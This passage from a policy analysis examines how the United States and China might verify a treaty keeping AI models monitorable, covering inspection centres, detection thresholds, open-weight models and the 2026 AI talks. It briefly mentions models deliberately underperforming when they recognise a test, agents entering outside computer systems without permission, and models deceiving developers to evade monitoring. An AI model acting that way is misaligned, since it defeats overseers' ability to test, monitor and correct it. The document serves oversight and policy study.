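4. It runs tests that the inspecting country has supplied and can also keep secret. They might calculate the model's depth or measure how much misbehaviour a monitor misses.
5. It releases only the results.

Such a centre could reveal a single number instead of the whole design that an ordinary inspection would expose. This would weaken Coe and Vaynman's trade-off but could not remove it, because each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the building, the chips or the tests.

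The trusted equipment could be the AI chips themselves or separate devices attached to a data centre's network. Some leading AI chips already have features for "confidential computing", which let two parties run an agreed calculation on data that neither reveals to the other, but MIRI warns that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Separate devices would record commitments to everything that passes through the network. The Oxford study suggests that countries might design and install them with as little as several months of concentrated work, but it also identifies many open questions about cost and difficulty at full scale. Adding new security features to AI chips would take years, because the chips are extremely complex and their makers guard the designs closely.

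Even perfect security would not make the tests reliable. A model might perform worse on purpose when it recognised a test, and MIRI notes that as of 2026 models were improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. An architecture rule's greatest advantage in a treaty between rivals may be that it requires less of the neutral centre, because calculating a model's depth does not depend on how the model behaves.

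### What nuclear inspection teaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to decide where to send inspectors. Wasil and colleagues also point to START, the American and Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, as a model for promises to exchange data and not to interfere with satellites. A monitorability treaty could likewise combine declarations with outside checks. Each country would declare its frontier models and data centres, then use customs records, energy data and satellites to look for omissions in the other's declaration before asking for a visit.

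Better verification can also make new agreements possible. The Oxford study cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible partly because the superpowers had found new ways to verify missiles. Governments that want the option of a monitorability treaty later therefore have a reason to fund verification research now, even if they doubt they will ever sign one. The study also recommends that they keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that future inspectors could enter the data centres without seeing the military sites.

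The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on what inspectors look for. Enriched uranium is a physical material that a laboratory can measure, and making it takes a large plant, whereas a forbidden architecture is a few thousand lines of code that a developer could delete before a visit and restore the next day. Nuclear inspectors can also seal a room and find out later whether anyone has opened it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a cryptographic commitment, which would show that a developer had changed the model since the last check, but only on machines that both sides had agreed to monitor.

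### Open-weight models

Much of this apparatus is unnecessary for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, read their architecture, calculate their depth and test them with any monitor for as long as they like. Sheffield and colleagues could calculate the depths of Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they do not know the depths of closed American models.

A treaty between the United States and China would have an unusual starting point. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American researchers can already check many of China's leading models without entering the country, but Chinese researchers can't do the same for Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. For models already on the market, American companies are therefore more secretive than Chinese ones, although American officials tend to ask how they could verify China's compliance.

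Inspectors can learn little from open weights about how the developer trained the model, and they can't tell from them whether the developer keeps a different model for its own research or for the government. A developer that wanted to hide an unreadable model could stop publishing. An inspector can confirm that a published model met the rule on the day of its release, but publication makes the rule harder to enforce afterwards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to reason less readably, and no inspector could find every copy.

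### How much detection is enough

Verification does not have to be perfect to make cheating unattractive. In the earlier example with the higher costs, a state gets 5 if it complies with a joint rule and 7 if it secretly free-rides. Suppose that a state caught cheating suffers a penalty worth 3, and let *p* be the chance of catching it. Cheating then brings 7 − 3p on average, so the state does better to comply if

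7 − 3p < 5, or p > 2/3

Inspectors would have to catch more than two cheats in three. With a penalty of 8, anything above one in four would be enough.

The threshold depends heavily on the monitorability tax. The example assumes a tax of 3. If the tax fell to 2, compliance would bring 6, and inspectors would only need to catch more than a third of cheats. If it rose to 4, compliance would bring 4, and a state would be no worse off cheating even if it were certain to be caught. A treaty that states could easily enforce at one level of tax might therefore fail if a single advance in latent reasoning raised the tax.

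False accusations raise the threshold too. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*, the payoff from complying falls to 5 − 3*f*, and *p* must be greater than *f* + 2/3. If they wrongly accuse one honest state in ten, they must catch about 77% of cheats. This counts against rules that rely on noisy tests of behaviour, and in favour of a depth limit that a violator would exceed a thousandfold.

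Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if their failures are independent. Three methods that each catch 30% of cheats would together catch 66%, just short of the threshold, and a fourth would raise the total to 76%. Wasil and colleagues compare such methods to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. But a state that hid a whole data centre would defeat the inspection, the records and the chip count together, so real combinations of methods would catch fewer cheats than this.

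Inspectors who reran a sample of recorded jobs would be much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If they reran a random 1% of a data centre's jobs and could recognise every job in the sample that used a forbidden model, they would have a two-thirds chance of catching a violator after about 110 such jobs. A company that served an unreadable model to the public would run that many within seconds. A small team that used one for a few dozen research experiments would probably escape, even though a rival state might fear that research most.

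How quickly inspectors detect cheating matters as much as how certain they are to detect it. Governments may insist that inspectors examine only old records, to protect current secrets, and the Oxford study lists this delay among the terms states would have to negotiate. In the example, a state that cheats gains 2 for every year it goes undetected. If inspectors could examine only records at least two years old, the state would gain 4 before anyone could accuse it, so the penalty of 3 would no longer deter it even if detection were certain.

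## Whether the governments that matter want an agreement

A rule that inspectors could check would still need governments willing to adopt it. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they promised nothing about monitorability. France, Canada and a few other countries went slightly further without them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Parties | What they undertook | Bearing on monitorability |
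|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Dialogue and incident channel | United States, China | To exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | None stated |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Testing could bring some transparency |
| Reported 15 November | Supply-chain pact | United States and eight partners | To protect AI technologies and supplies exposed to China | None reported |
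| 19 November | Shenzhen understanding | United States, China | By the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions | None stated |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General's call | Addressed to all countries | Nothing yet; he asked for a global framework within a year | Independent oversight would need some transparency |

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans found them "candid and constructive" and that both sides signalled interest in continuing. The two governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls that gap remarkable, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents it was causing (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing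 and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). President Trump and President Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

The new dialogue began in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American side (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The first session was part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). This puts AI on the agenda of senior officials who already meet regularly, but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the dialogue. In September, the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months.

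The United States and China settled their next steps on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two governments' statements. The countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither passage mentions monitoring, readable reasoning or transparency, or places any duty on developers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

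The American text scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). China's public summary did not list that topic. A week later the governments had still not announced a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

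By late November there was no public sign that officials had held the promised session. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so their conversation may have taken the place of a technical meeting. Their governments' accounts of the conversation do not cover how to test models or run the incident channel.

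### The Shenzhen statement on military AI

The main result from Shenzhen was an understanding about human control of military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he gave three versions of it: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would require a human to be involved even when a drone chooses a single target, while the third might let the same drone choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.

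The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader deal on safety management, but neither government's account lists any such guardrails. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

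The understanding is broader and much harder to define than the one the two countries' presidents reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but can't judge the list without some idea of how the system produced it. Human control of military AI therefore depends partly on monitorability. A government could accept the aim and still buy systems that no officer could follow, and its rival would have little chance of finding out.

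### How sharing incidents differs from a duty to stay monitorable

An incident alert tells another government about something that has already gone wrong, whereas a monitorability duty would apply to every covered model before anything went wrong and would restrict what developers could build. Sending an alert may embarrass a government, but agreeing to an alert channel brings no monitorability tax and would barely weaken its competitive position. In the two-state illustration, *t* and *r* would both be close to zero. A state could therefore gain from the channel even if it would never accept a monitorability rule.

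Some of the channel's supporters want to keep it that undemanding. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, limited to technical information about shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft and loss of control. The two sides would also use it for routine exchanges, so that it would work when they needed it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, uses the two countries' military talks on safety at sea as one model. It finds that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

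In mid-November, nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose work on incident laws is discussed above, warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This could happen after an incident like those of 2026, in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. A government that found a foreign company's agent in a ministry's network would have to decide quickly whether someone had sent it.

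An agreement on alerts could nonetheless lead towards monitorability, because a government can report only what someone has noticed. Suppose two countries' developers each have 20 serious incidents a year. Monitors catch 80% of them in the first country and 30% in the second, so the first reports 16 incidents and the second reports 6. The country with the better monitors then looks almost three times as dangerous. If both also disclosed how much their monitors miss, each could divide the reported incidents by the share caught and get 20 for both countries. A country that reported honestly would soon have a reason to ask its partner how much its monitors miss, and to ask for common tests to support the answer.

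Alerts also create a demand for evidence, because a government whose agent had broken into a foreign system would want to prove that it was an accident. The agent's written reasoning could help if the developer had kept it, people could read it and the other government believed it was genuine. The first condition would justify a duty to store the chain of thought, and the second a duty to keep it readable. The third would require some of the verification tools described in the previous section. However, two governments that distrusted each other might prefer to exchange short notices and keep the evidence to themselves.

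A Chinese commentary on the talks points towards a more demanding channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people on both sides. It expected the next round to start with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The two governments would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and how to deal with a side that failed to report. Alerts would then be an obligation with consequences, which logogram advises against. The commentary argues that reports are needed to build a record of cases, without which nobody can control the risks or learn how they develop.

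The same commentary quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could try out cooperation first while the federal government moves more slowly. California's frontier AI law already defines a category that includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. California cannot make a treaty with China, but its law could supply wording for one. If the US and China adopted a similar category, their channel would cover monitoring failures for the first time.

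### Agreements without the two powers

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, adopted on 9 November, goes further than the American-Chinese texts in covering outside testing. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

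The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. Two leading American developers did, so they have made an international promise that their own government has not. It would be hard to show that they had broken it, because the call has no deadline and covers outside testing only "where appropriate". A company that has done no outside testing can say that it will do so later, or decide that none is needed. The call could still be useful if the signers agreed on what outside testers should measure. A test of how much misbehaviour escapes a monitor would fit within its terms without a new agreement.

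Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot make any country accept one. A year is a short time to negotiate an international agreement, since the Basel Accord on bank capital took five years from the American law that prompted it. But it is a long time in AI, where a single release in 2026, GPT-6 Astra, changed what people thought monitors could catch.

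China and the United States disagree about the forum for governing AI. When asked in September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The bilateral dialogue is therefore the only forum where both governments currently agree to discuss risk, though China does not consider it sufficient.

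The international network of AI institutes, whose joint guidance on evaluation was discussed earlier, does more technical work than any of these forums. China does not belong to it, but Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could let Chinese officials compare methods with the United States, which does. That would be easier than admitting China to the network, which would require the members' consent. The exchange would also be a good place to discuss how to test monitors.

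### What China has said it wants

Chinese leaders talk more readily about controlling AI than about how to do it. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. In Washington in September he spoke of guarding against the misuse of AI, a danger that comes from people. In Shenzhen in November he spoke of keeping AI under human control, which concerns the systems themselves and is closer to what monitoring addresses. Both dangers are now part of China's official case for cooperation, though two short statements are too little evidence to infer much from their order.

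The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, before these talks, comes closer to addressing monitorability. It lists the difficulty of explaining AI systems among their risks and calls for developers to keep improving their explanations of how systems are built and how they reason. The framework is guidance, with no test or penalty, and it came out just before models that reason at length became common. But a Chinese negotiator who wanted to support a monitorability rule could present the rule as an extension of existing Chinese policy rather than an American idea.

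China may also be willing to restrict its own companies in the name of control. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export control list, partly because the technology might escape control or spread improperly (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). The restrictions would also keep valuable technology from other countries, so they are weak evidence of concern about safety. They might complicate a monitorability agreement if sharing methods for training readable models required a licence, though the ministries say normal international exchanges could continue.

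Chinese laboratories have given less indication of what they would accept, and their conduct is mixed evidence at best. DeepSeek worked to keep its R1 model's reasoning readable, and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which lets foreigners check the architecture. But both choices also have commercial advantages, and a company that makes them voluntarily may still resist a rule requiring them.

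Specialists in China expect progress to be narrow. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would start with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, shared terms and communication about incidents. Like LaRoche, she fears that one country could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri goes further and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those requirements could include a monitorability test. Of the topics now under discussion, pre-release requirements are the closest to a duty on developers.

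### What American policy allows

The Trump administration has accepted talks, alerts, comparisons of testing methods and political statements about military use. At home it relies on the voluntary White House Accord. None of these requires an American developer to give up a more capable design, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

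His objection to *global* regulation does not necessarily rule out a narrow agreement with China alone. According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", and at the same summit he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. But he has not said he would bind American companies if China did the same, and a monitorability agreement would need that offer.

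American specialists who favour cooperation also recommend modest steps. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests beginning with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Brookings and Tsinghua University have led an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, says that the dialogue takes place in a context of "mutual interest", but that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these issues. Shared interest is enough to start official talks, but in an assurance game that lack of trust could still prevent an agreement.

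### Moves in the other direction

While preparing for the Shenzhen summit, the United States was also organising other countries against Chinese influence over AI supplies. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks. A reporter raised the pact at the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 16 November, putting the number of partners at nine. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

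A supply-chain pact does not prevent an agreement on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while each kept sensitive technology from the other. But this pact may affect what China would accept. If it leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips, promising not to use efficient latent designs will be a greater sacrifice for them.

Washington also tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the summit, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. This weakens one of the incentives discussed earlier, because offering more H200s will not persuade Beijing to accept a monitorability rule if Chinese companies are not buying all they are allowed to. Offering better chips might,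 but current American policy rules that out.

### An opening or a show

On an optimistic reading, the incidents of 2026 have made an agreement possible. Chatham House argued in March that rapid progress might require a crisis, and governments have since moved faster than usual. After more than two years of silence, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue, held its first session and promised an incident channel within about four months. 玉渊谭天 found people on both sides more hopeful in October than a few months before.

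Leaders' attitudes also changed. In September Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media treated an American developer's warnings as a way to help the United States. Before the end of the month, the two governments agreed to exchange views on those risks. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research organisation, saw the summit's working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable (Associated Press, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The same report found no major breakthrough.

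On the pessimistic reading, the talks let both governments look responsible while they compete. In September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he repeated that American laboratories had to keep their lead, this time as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will find it hard to accept any requirement that holds back its own laboratories if China might avoid it. The missing details also support this reading, because officials who urgently wanted warning of the next incident could have named the people who would answer the phone.

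The evidence so far fits both readings, because the steps the two governments have taken required so little of them. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two readings are equally likely. Suppose also that a government that wanted an agreement would have a 95% chance of setting up an incident channel, and one that only wanted to appear cooperative would have an 80% chance. Seeing the channel announced should then raise the observer's confidence in the optimistic reading from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54).

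A more demanding step would be much better evidence of sincerity. If a sincere government would take it half the time and an insincere one 5% of the time, seeing it would raise an observer's confidence from 50% to about 91%. Not seeing it would lower that confidence to about 34%, which would weaken the optimistic reading without refuting it. The probabilities are invented, but the difference between easy and demanding steps doesn't depend on their exact values.

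The most useful step to watch for is a published definition of a reportable incident. It would have to include cases in which a model evaded its developer's monitoring, set a deadline for reporting them, and require developers to keep the records that explain what happened. Companies in both countries would then have a duty to report, and each government would have to admit failures it could otherwise hide. The definition would not require inspectors or limits on model design, so a government that refused even this would be very unlikely to accept a monitorability treaty. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them an early opportunity to announce the definition.

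Another test comes in January, when the trade truce runs out. If the two governments let it lapse and their officials kept discussing AI incidents, that would show that the dialogue does not depend on good relations over tariffs.
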